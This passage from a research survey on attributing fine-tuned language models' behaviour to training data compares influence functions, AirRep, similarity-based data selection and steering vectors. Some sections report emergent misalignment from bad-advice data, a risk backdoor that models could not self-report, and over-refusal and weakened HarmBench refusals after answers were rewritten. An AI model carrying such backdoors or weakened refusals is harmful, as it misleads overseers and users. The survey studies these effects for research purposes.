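MAGIC's result is much better than the correlations of 0.276 to 0.665 that Deng and colleagues got on Llama, although their formula also followed AdamW's updates. This may be partly because MAGIC requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures need modification to meet this condition. MAGIC's result is also for one particular run, so a developer who wants to know the data's usual effect has to average over several runs.

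For each held-out question, MAGIC needs a backward pass through training that takes about as much computation as training. Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by measuring weighted combinations of questions in a single pass and estimating the individual results from them. They tested the method on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

### Redundancy and group effects

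Duplicates, like random variation, can make sums of scores predict badly. If training on ten copies of the Budapest pair has the same effect as training on one, removing any single copy changes nothing, so the individual effects add up to zero. Removing all ten, however, loses the full 0.47 nats.

The sum of the individual effects can also be larger than the effect of removing the examples together. For example, a model might be trained on one pair that places the invented town of Velm on the river Osk, and another in which the Osk flows into the Black Sea. The held-out question is which sea the river through Velm flows into. If the model needs both pairs for a gain of 0.6 nats, removing either one eliminates the whole gain. The individual effects then add up to 1.2 nats, twice the loss from removing both.

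Sun and colleagues derive a correction for redundancy within the theory of influence functions. Let $\phi(z)=H^{-1/2}\nabla\ell(z)$ be an example's gradient adjusted for curvature. The ordinary group score adds up the products $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(z_i)$ for test example $x$ and training examples $z_i$. The next term in the expansion weights each product by

$$\alpha(z_i,S)=\phi(z_i)\cdot\sum_{z_j\in S}\phi(z_j),$$

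which is large when an example's gradient points the same way as the rest of the group's. For removal, this term generally adds to the effect of a group of similar examples, because removing them also removes the curvature that helped to hold the parameters in place. The derivation neglects third and higher derivatives of the loss and keeps the usual assumptions of influence functions, which fine-tuning does not satisfy.

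### Further training of the finished model

Some experiments avoid retraining by training the fine-tuned model for a few more steps. This is much faster, but it measures the effect of training on an example now, not what the example contributed during the original run. Once the model has learned example C from the one-step derivation, another step on it has almost no effect, so C would seem never to have mattered.

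In an early experiment of this kind, *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) wrote statements about made-up things and fine-tuned the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model separately on each one. After each run, they measured the change in loss per token on all the other statements. The effects depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. For instance, training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" left "A is bigger than C" no more likely than "C is bigger than A". The model handled such relations much better when given the statements in the prompt instead.

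This supports using lexical overlap as a baseline, at least for very short training on isolated sentences. But Phi-3 is now an old, small model, and one pass over one statement is far from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model sees many related examples. The experiment is also relevant to the reverse test from the section on likelihoods, because effects between statements in Phi-3 were generally not symmetric, whereas effects between pairs of images in a small image classifier roughly were.

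### AirRep: learning vectors from retrained models

Sun and colleagues propose AirRep, which compares vectors as RepSim does but trains the encoder, the network that turns texts into vectors, to predict the results of retraining. The first four steps below produce the encoder's training data.

1. Draw 10,000 validation examples and 100,000 training examples from a large instruction data set.
2. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 training examples, and fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B on each for two epochs.
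3. Record each model's loss on every validation example. Standardise the losses across the 100 models and flip the sign, so that a higher number means a more helpful subset.
4. Repeat this 100 times, for a total of 10,000 fine-tuned models.
5. Train an encoder whose scores put the subsets in the same order as these results.

The encoder starts as GTE-Small, an embedding model with 30 million parameters, and turns each example into a vector of 384 numbers. Sun and colleagues trained one version on FLAN and another on UltraChat, a large set of conversations.

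AirRep predicts a subset's helpfulness by comparing the test example $x$ with each training example $z_i$ in the subset and taking a weighted average:

$$f(x,S)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i s_i,\qquad s_i=\text{Enc}(x)\cdot\text{Enc}(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|s_j|}} .$$

Sun and colleagues call this attention-based pooling. It gives most of the weight to the few examples with strong positive or negative scores, so that hundreds of irrelevant ones do not dilute their effect. In a subset of four examples with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the strong example has a weight of 0.71 and the subset scores 1.42, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. Further strong examples have diminishing returns. If a second of the four also scores 2, the subset's score rises only to 1.76.

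But it doesn't detect redundancy as such. Unlike the influence-function correction, each weight depends on the examples' similarity to $x$, not on their similarity to one another. So a second copy of the Budapest pair counts as much as a different pair with the same score, even if only the different pair teaches the model something new.

The training loss compares two subsets at a time. If subset $i$ was more helpful than subset $j$, with standardised results $r_i>r_j$, the pair adds

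$$-\,w_{ij}\,\log\sigma(f_i-f_j)$$

to the loss, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the difference $r_i-r_j$, capped at 5, or zero if the difference is below 0.1. This stops the encoder from learning the order of subsets whose results differ only by chance. For example, suppose the results differ by 0.6. If the encoder prefers the wrong subset by 0.2, the pair adds 0.48 to the loss, and if it prefers the right one by 0.2, the pair adds 0.36.

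### How well the scores predict retraining

Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on data sets excluded from the encoder's training data. For each, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 new random subsets and computed the LDS, reported on a scale of 100. SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe answers, and Tulu is a mixture of instruction data. TF-IDF compares texts by their words, giving rare words more weight. LoGra is the compressed influence function by Choe and colleagues.

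| Method | Average | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden states | 3.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 |
| GTE-Small, untrained for attribution | 7.65 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 |
| TF-IDF | 9.98 | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 11.33 | 14.75 | 9.21 | 10.75 | 10.60 |
| LESS | 16.16 | 16.40 | 9.59 | 13.02 | 25.63 |
| LoGra | 18.45 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 |
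| AirRep | 26.23 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 |

Untrained similarity did very badly. Outside SafeRLHF, the hidden states and the embedding model both scored below 2, and simple word matching beat both on average. The embedding model's average of 7.65 comes almost entirely from SafeRLHF, perhaps because harmful and harmless texts are easy to tell apart. The hidden-state method here differs slightly from RepSim because it averages the vectors of all tokens instead of using the last one. Sun and colleagues chose this version after comparing several designs. The hidden states came from a model with only half a billion parameters, and a larger model's might do better.

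AirRep is clearly the best on average. Its advantage is large on Alpaca and SafeRLHF, small on FLAN, and almost zero on Tulu.

Even 26.23 is a weak correlation. If the predicted and actual results are roughly normally distributed, AirRep picks the better of two random subsets about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for LoGra and 51 per cent for the hidden states, where chance is 50. Part of the shortfall must come from random variation, since Sun and colleagues fine-tuned only one model per subset. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the highest possible score was closer to 90 or 40. The comparison between methods is still fair, because they all predicted the same models' losses.

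A second experiment shows that a known-answer test can be a poor measure of these effects. Sun and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked training example came from the same source as the test example, much as in the identical class test. On Tulu, GTE-Small and a smaller version of LoGra both scored 76.6 per cent, but their LDS on the same data was 1.14 and 10.16 respectively. On SafeRLHF, where the label was safe or unsafe, GTE-Small found the right class more often than AirRep (90.6 per cent against 87.2), but its LDS was much lower.

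### Ablation, transfer and cost

Sun and colleagues also measured how much each part of AirRep contributes. Training the encoder while keeping a plain average over examples raised the mean LDS from 7.65 to 19.82. Training it with attention-based pooling instead raised the score to 26.23. Adding the same pooling to GTE-Small or LoGra without further training made little difference.

Comparing short vectors can predict the results of retraining about as well as the best gradient method, provided the vectors are learned for that task. The untrained embedding is weak because of what its similarities measure, not because it uses similarity. The same may be true of the fine-tuned model's hidden states, but AirRep doesn't test this directly because its encoder reads only the text. A researcher could test it by training a small network on top of those states with the same loss.

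The encoder's scores also work for other models. Trained only on results from Qwen2.5-0.5B, AirRep did about as well as the best gradient methods on Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. On a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, it beat LoGra even when LoGra used that model's own gradients. This suggests that the encoder mostly learned which texts tend to help with which others, regardless of the model. Like an external embedding model, AirRep gives the same ranking for every fine-tuned model unless the developer trains a new encoder.

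Producing the 10,000 fine-tuned models took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training the encoder took about five more hours on eight GPUs, for a total of roughly 200 GPU-hours. A smaller version, trained on about 100,000 examples, was better than LoGra with a similar vector size. Including its training time, that version is faster than LoGra when scoring more than about 475,000 examples. In 24 GPU-hours, it can process over 100 million examples, while LoGra can process about 2 million. Training a new encoder just to score the 5,000 pairs in the Vienna case would not be worthwhile, but an existing one could score them almost instantly.

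### Choosing training data by similarity

A method with a very low LDS can still choose useful training data. Sun and colleagues had each method select 1,000 FLAN examples for each of 66 tasks, then fine-tuned models on the selections. GTE-Small, whose LDS on FLAN was 0.92, chose better data than random selection at every model size. The gradient methods chose even better data, but with the settings used, selection took longer than training on the full data. Models trained on AirRep's selections did about as well as those trained on the gradient methods' selections or on the full data.

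The reason is that random subsets differ much less from one another than selected ones do. Suppose 3 per cent of a large pool is about rivers. A random subset of 1,000 examples will usually contain between 20 and 40 about rivers. A method that recognises river examples but can't tell which ones help most has little basis for comparing such subsets. If it selects the data itself, it can choose 1,000 river examples. This ability is especially useful on FLAN, because the pool contains training examples for the same 66 tasks.

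*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested selection on a much larger scale. Its similarity method, RDS+, represents each example by a position-weighted average of the base model's last-layer hidden states and compares examples by cosine similarity. The method cycles through the query examples, each time adding the nearest training example not yet selected, until the set is full. The researchers selected 10,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks, fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 2 7B on each selection, and averaged the benchmark scores.

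| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too much computation |
| Embedding model, GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Embedding model, NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ scored highest with both pools, and it improved with the larger one while several other methods got worse. Nearly two-thirds of its lead over random selection from the large pool came from AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests (53.5 against 29.0), and GSM8K (33.9 against 16.5). The differences on MMLU and BBH were under three points. RDS+ picked more data with written-out reasoning for GSM8K, so much of the benefit may come from matching the kind of answer rather than particular facts. In DATE-LM, by contrast, RepSim's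 selections were hardly distinguishable from random ones on benchmarks that included GSM8K. The studies differ in the data pool, the model and the way hidden states are pooled, and any of these could explain the different results.

Ivison and colleagues also chose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven benchmarks. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection, 49.5 for a human-curated mixture, and 50.8 for the entire pool. On a newer pool of 939,000 examples, with Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ had a smaller lead over random selection, 76.1 to 74.7. Each RDS+ score comes from a single run, so a lead that small is weak evidence that RDS+ is better. When the computation for selection was included, RDS+ was more efficient than training on additional random data only for sets of roughly 326,000 examples or more.

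Smaller models, even from other families, could also select good data for Llama 2. As with AirRep, this suggests that much of the useful information is in the texts and not specific to the model being trained. The raw hidden states also leave room for improvement. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compressed the representations before comparing them and reports benchmark averages 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than those of RDS+.

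### Removing the top-ranked examples

If a model trains well on examples selected for similarity, those examples are good training material, but they may not have produced the gains of a model trained on all the data. Rosser and Lee tested this in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on 25,000 examples and identified seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that a method ranked highest, then fine-tuned again from the same starting point.

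For most behaviours, with refusal the main exception, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. For instance, removing the top 10 per cent didn't make the model any less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 1.2 per cent of the examples contained the word "feeling".

The methods did work in a control test with a known source. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary ones, which produced emergent misalignment. Each method then removed 6,000 examples. The hidden-state method measures the direction in which fine-tuning shifts the model's hidden states on prompts that bring out the behaviour. It scores each training example by how far the example's own hidden states moved in that direction. The probe is a simple classifier applied to hidden states, and the judge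 is a language model that reads the examples.

| Removal method | Bad-advice examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Hidden-state shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the hidden-state method did, but the model retrained after its filtering gave twice as many misaligned replies. A known-answer test would have ranked EK-FAC higher. Chance variation between runs may explain some of the difference, but some bad-advice examples may also have mattered much more than others.

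### Rewriting the examples instead

Removing training examples and giving them extra weight both leave the original answers unchanged. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares these interventions with a stronger one, which keeps the prompt but replaces the answer. The researchers studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 training examples by their estimated effect on the likelihood of abstaining, and took the 1,600 highest and 1,600 lowest scorers. For each intervention, they retrained from the base model with the data in the same order.

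Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Replacing their answers with a statement such as "I am unable to provide a useful response" had a much larger effect. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest scorers rewritten | Lowest scorers rewritten |
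|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Some of this increase was over-refusal. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77 to 68 per cent when the lowest-scoring examples were given new answers. Replacing the answers with compliant ones made the models abstain less, and the effect was again larger than for random examples.

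The same contrast appeared in OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. On the HarmBench test, where a higher score is safer, the unmodified model scored 0.84. Deleting examples or giving them extra weight left the score between 0.81 and 0.86. Giving examples compliant answers lowered it to 0.63 when the examples were random and to 0.42 when they were the highest scorers.

These results do not confirm the influence estimates, which were predictions about the original answers. The one-step formula suggests another explanation for why rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking. An example's effect depends on the kernel, which connects it to the held-out input, and on the residual, which depends on its answer. An example can have an extreme score in either direction only if the kernel connects it strongly to the test questions. Deleting it still changes little if the model has little left to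 learn from the original answer, or can learn the same thing from other examples. A new answer creates a large new residual, which has a large effect on the test questions because the connection is still strong.

A comparison with hidden states fits this explanation. The researchers found a direction in the hidden states that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and selected the training examples furthest along it. Giving these examples compliant answers worked about as well as doing so for the influence-selected ones. Giving them abstaining answers had much less effect, probably because many already had such answers.

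## Gains that come from a change shared by all inputs

Deleting the examples that a method ranks highest often leaves a behaviour almost unchanged, as Rosser and Lee found for most of the behaviours they studied. This may be because the behaviour doesn't depend on any small group of examples. Fine-tuning sometimes adds roughly the same vector to the hidden states of every input, and thousands of training examples can all push that vector the same way. A search for the nearest example still returns one of them, but removing it has no more effect than removing any other.

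### A shared vector in numbers

Suppose fine-tuning trains nothing but one vector $v$, which the model adds to the final hidden state of every input. A small step on training example $u$ changes $v$ by $\eta W^\top r_u$, so the effect on held-out input $o$ is

$$\Delta \log p(y_o\mid o)\approx \eta\,(W^\top r_u)\cdot(W^\top r_o).$$

The one-step formula for the output matrix also contained the similarity of the hidden states, $h_u\cdot h_o$. That factor is missing here because the model adds the same vector whatever the hidden state is, so hidden-state similarity can predict an example's effect only if similar questions also have similar residuals.

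To see what this does to a removal experiment, suppose the base model gives "The" a probability of 0.8 and the correct name 0.2 at the start of every answer, including the answer to the Vienna question. Fine-tuning can only lower the logit of "The", by the same amount $c$ for every question. The correct name then has probability $p = 1/(1+4e^{-c})$, and each training pair pushes $c$ up in proportion to $1-p$, the probability still on "The". Adding up many small steps on $n$ pairs gives

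$$\tfrac14 e^{c}+c-\tfrac14 = kn,$$

where $k$ depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. The table assumes that all 5,000 pairs together bring $c$ to 4.

| Pairs removed | $c$ | Probability of "Danube" | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 0.932 | 1.539 |
| 50 | 3.99 | 0.931 | 1.538 |
| 2,500 | 3.15 | 0.853 | 1.450 |
| 4,500 | 1.18 | 0.448 | 0.807 |

Removing the 50 nearest pairs reduces the gain by 0.0008 nats, the same as removing any other 50. If the gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, detecting that loss would take more than 100,000 runs with the pairs and as many without them. A model trained on half the data keeps 94 per cent of the gain, because the gradients from the remaining pairs stay larger for longer. If the developer also kept the number of training steps fixed, removing pairs would not change the gain.

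This is an extreme form of the redundancy that duplicates cause. The effects of removing each pair on its own add up to 0.08 nats, about 5 per cent of the gain. TracIn would give every pair an equal share of the gain, about 0.0003 nats, so it would not rank them. RepSim would still rank the Budapest pair first.

### LoRA as a steering vector

Interpretability researchers call such an addition a steering vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, defines it as a constant vector added to a model's hidden states at inference to change the output without changing the weights. It also points out that LoRA comes close to this. A rank-1 LoRA adds the matrix $ba^\top$ to a layer, so for an incoming activation $z$ it contributes the fixed direction $b$ multiplied by $a\cdot z$, and only the multiplier depends on the input.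 If all activations share a large common part and $a$ points along it, the multiplier is nearly the same for every activation, and the LoRA acts almost like a constant vector.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that something close to this happens in practice. In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model can answer new kinds of questions using what its training examples jointly imply, although no single example states it. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks from earlier work. They also froze the model and trained only a steering vector on the same data.

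| Task | Training examples | Held-out test | Trained vector compared with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices between two options, always the risky one or always the safe one, without labels | Describing itself as risky or safe | As good or better |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a six-letter codename | Describing the function in words or code | As good or better |
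| Locations | Distances and directions from a codenamed city to other cities | Naming the city and answering questions about it | As good or better |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices when a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Reporting that it has a backdoor | Both fail |

Most of the analysis concerns LoRA on a single layer, which often generalised as well as or better than LoRA on every layer. On the functions and locations tasks, LoRA on every layer almost completely failed the held-out tests, probably because it overfitted.

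To see what the LoRA had learned, Wang and colleagues recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the three tasks other than the backdoor, almost all the cosines between these vectors had absolute values close to 1, so the LoRA changed the hidden states along nearly the same line for both texts. Absolute cosines ignore sign and length, so the vectors could still have pointed in opposite directions or differed in size.

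They then averaged the LoRA's additions into a single vector and added that to the original model. On the functions task, this restored part of the ability, but the results varied more and generalised less well than the LoRA's. A vector trained from scratch did better, which shows that one vector is enough to produce the gain, but not that the LoRA's own gain came from one. The vector for safe behaviour was at least partly interpretable. When the researchers multiplied it by the output matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

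The functions and locations tasks are exceptions. The researchers added the trained vector only at the codename's tokens, so it worked as part of a rule and affected only inputs that contain the codename. This makes the relevant training examples easy to identify. Five training runs on the same function produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, so the vector wasn't unique.

On the backdoor task, models trained with LoRA or with the vector almost always made the right choices on new examples of the trained kind, but they couldn't report the backdoor. The researchers added the vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, so it is surprising that a vector could learn this task. A possible explanation is that the vector changes the last token's attention so that it picks up the trigger when there is one. When the researchers restored the original attention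 queries at that token, the backdoor stopped working. Adding the same vector to every input can therefore affect different inputs very differently.

Evidence from full fine-tuning suggests that shared directions can arise without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies student models that acquire a trait, such as a love of cats, by training on number sequences from a teacher model that has it. The researchers used a steering vector to give the teacher its trait, then measured how closely the change in the student's hidden states aligned with that vector. With LoRA, the similarity passed 0.5 for every trait within 1,000 steps. With full fine-tuning, it was above 0.3 for every trait, and the students picked up the traits less strongly. Searching for the training example most similar to a question about cats would not help explain the student's answer, because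 none of the number sequences resemble the question.

A steering vector can't replace every fine-tune. In a transformer, each block adds its output $F(x)$ to its input $x$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a block's weights changes only $F(x)$, while steering after the block changes the whole sum $x+F(x)$. The two methods can therefore learn different functions, and training both gave better results on real data than training either alone.

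### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning shifts the hidden states of all inputs, the shift should be visible on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Each model had been fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as to learn false facts about baking or to give bad medical advice.

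1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences at each position over all the texts.
4. Translate the averages into words, and also add them to the fine-tuned model's hidden states to see what it writes.

For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the type of model. The researchers then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. When the agent had these results and could ask the models five questions, it identified the general purpose in 91 per cent of cases. Without the results, it succeeded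 in only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

A readable trace could still be a harmless by-product, so Minder and colleagues tested whether it affected the loss. If $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, the matrix $P=\bar\delta\bar\delta^\top/\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2$ picks out the part of a hidden state that lies along it. They replaced only that part with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

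Replacing the shared direction raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, so that direction accounted for some of what the models had gained there. Replacing unrelated directions in the same way had almost no effect in two of the models. In those two, replacing the shared direction also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that replacing almost any direction did some damage.

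Mixing in other data weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 training texts about a false fact and added web text. Even 4,000 web texts made the traces much fainter, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces with the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

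A constant vector helps most when all the training examples have something in common. In the Vienna case, the 5,000 pairs cover many subjects but all have short answers. A constant vector would therefore probably encode brevity rather than anything about rivers, but it could still account for most of the gain.

### Strengthening what the model already had

A change can be shared by many inputs without being a constant vector. Fine-tuning may improve a mechanism the base model already uses, and every input that relies on that mechanism then benefits.

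*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. The team studied the old Llama-7B model and versions of it that they or others had fine-tuned. The test described seven boxes and their contents, then asked what one box contained. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy from 66 to 82 per cent, with or without LoRA, although the arithmetic data contained no boxes.

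The researchers identified 72 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, which were enough to reproduce the base model's accuracy. The same heads alone reached 72 to 73 per cent accuracy in the arithmetic models, so most of the mechanism was still in place. Some heads detect the position of the correct box in the text, others pass the position on, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object. The fine-tuned models also used more heads for these same functions, about 175 in all.

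Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching to find where the improvement came from. They ran the base model and a fine-tuned model on the same question, then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in the base model with those from the fine-tuned one. If the base model's accuracy rises, those outputs account for some of the improvement. Patching the heads that fetch the object recovered the whole gain, and patching the heads that pass on the position recovered a good part of it.

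The experiment links the gain to a mechanism that existed before fine-tuning. It is hard to see why any particular sum in the arithmetic data would be the source of the answer about a box. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning mainly changed the heads that fetch the object, because those heads come last and their outputs in the fine-tuned model already reflect any improvements earlier in the network.

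If fine-tuning builds on existing mechanisms, the same training data should produce different gains depending on what the base model already represents. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* by inventing facts that follow a hidden rule. They gave each continent a random animal and trained the model on statements such as that the emblem of Italy in a certain novel shows a crab. The model was never shown the rule. They then tested whether it would also assign the crab, Europe's animal, to Munich, which was not in the training data.

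They did this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear classifier could read each relation, such as a place's continent, from the model's hidden states. In every model, this measure predicted accuracy on the held-out subjects, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 across relations. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the size of the relation, how common its subjects were and how well the model could recall the original facts.

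Recall alone was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. A model may know that Munich is in Europe and still not use that fact to learn about emblems. The errors fit the same explanation. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the wrong animal, the researchers translated the animal back into a continent. That continent was among the classifier's top three choices in 21.5 per cent of errors, against 8.8 per cent after shuffling the wrong answers. For the base model's top three choices, the figures were 11.5 and 7.3 per cent.

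The gain on Munich does not come from a constant vector, because different continents need different animals. The useful examples are the European ones, and a good similarity measure would presumably identify them. Any one of them is probably replaceable, and none would help much in a model that doesn't represent continents in a readable way. Plain cosine similarity may also miss the connection, because it uses all directions, while the classifier uses only those that matter for the relation.

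These results are correlational, but Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, changed the representations directly. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that connect cities. The training questions used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the test questions mixed the two.

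The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most did well on new questions of the trained kind, with a median accuracy of 0.89. No ranking of the fine-tuning examples could explain the spread in accuracy on the mixed questions, because all the models learned the same task.

The researchers next fed the true coordinates of the cities into the hidden states throughout training, which raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. They also trained two weak models to imitate the hidden states of a strong one, which raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. When the weak models imitated the strong model's outputs instead, their accuracy stayed at 0.07, even though the models' predictions became closer together.

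Similar experiments worked on real language models, though only small ones. The task was to combine two facts about invented people and places. Copying the deep-layer hidden states of a strong version of Pythia-160M into a weak one raised accuracy from 0.222 to 0.403. Keeping the weak model close to its own original states raised it to 0.256, so about a fifth of the improvement came from limiting how far the representation moved. Yang and Park didn't find a measurement that reliably identifies a good representation in advance.

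### The same facts, trained in a different order

Training order can also determine whether a model can use what it knows. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling et al., presented at a Japanese language-processing conference in March 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model the same facts. In two-stage training, the model first learns biographies and then question-answer pairs about some of the people. In mixed training, it sees both together. The held-out questions are about people whose biographies were in the training data but whose question-answer pairs were not.

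In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained models on artificial biographies and found 88.6 per cent recall on unseen questions after mixed training, against 9.7 per cent after two-stage training. Zhang and colleagues, who quote this result, instead fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on biographies of 10,000 invented people and questions about 5,000 of them. They found a smaller but still large difference, shown here in the order the biographies give the facts.

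| Fact | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| All | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Both models could still complete at least 97 per cent of the biographical statements, so forgetting can't explain the difference. The researchers argue that two-stage training leads the model to represent the same fact differently in a biography and in a question. When the model learns someone's job from a biography, the name, birth date, city and university come first, and its representation of the job comes to depend on them. A question supplies only the name and the kind of fact. Mixed training pushes the model towards a representation that works in both biographies and questions.

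The test used linear classifiers that predict the first token of the answer from a hidden state. A classifier trained on questions worked much less well on full biographies in the two-stage model, but transferred better in the mixed model. Shortening the biography to the single relevant sentence removed most of the mismatch, so the length of the preceding text seems to matter more than whether the text is a statement or a question. The comparison between the two models isn't perfectly controlled, since mixed training used 10,571 updates and two-stage training used 7,220.

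A longer version of *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) connects this to gradients, which become consistent across the two formats in mixed training. The two formats also update more of the same parameters. In the one-step formula, the kernel between a statement and the matching question grows, so learning the statement also makes the answer to the question more likely.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned in a less natural order, first learning facts from the question-answer pairs and only then connecting them to the biographies. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) compares this to studying to pass a test. It also reports that two-stage training works when the biographies are more varied, with accuracy rising from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent when each person had five differently worded and reordered biographies.

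A gain of this kind depends on both a specific example and a shared change. If a held-out question is about Meghan Charles's job, the model can only have learned the answer from her biography, so removing that biography should remove the gain. But the biography was also in the two-stage data, where it usually didn't help. The model could use it here because it also saw 30,000 question-answer pairs about other people at the right time in training. Removing any one of those pairs would probably change nothing. A known-answer test that counts only the biography as correct would therefore leave out the pairs' contribution.

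### A large change need not be the cause

The parts of a model that change most during fine-tuning need not be the source of a gain. Earlier measurements found the largest changes near the output, but Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, show that the task need not depend on those parts. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two data sets per task.

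They measured how much fine-tuning had changed the attention patterns and hidden states in every layer. They then used edge attribution patching to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the correct answer. This method uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a connection received its signal from a corrupted input, such as one without the words that express a sentiment. The 400 most important connections preserved at least 90 per cent of the models' performance. Actually corrupting those connections reduced performance far more than corrupting 400 random ones.

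The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. The hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Across models and tasks, Li and colleagues found only a weak relation between the size of a change and its causal importance.

This is good evidence against using the size of a change to measure its importance. It doesn't identify the cause of the gain, though, because the method measures what the fine-tuned model requires for the task. A connection could be essential both before and after fine-tuning without contributing to the gain. Cross-model patching addresses the gain more directly because it compares the base model with and without the fine-tuned model's activations.

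### Attributing a direction instead of a test answer

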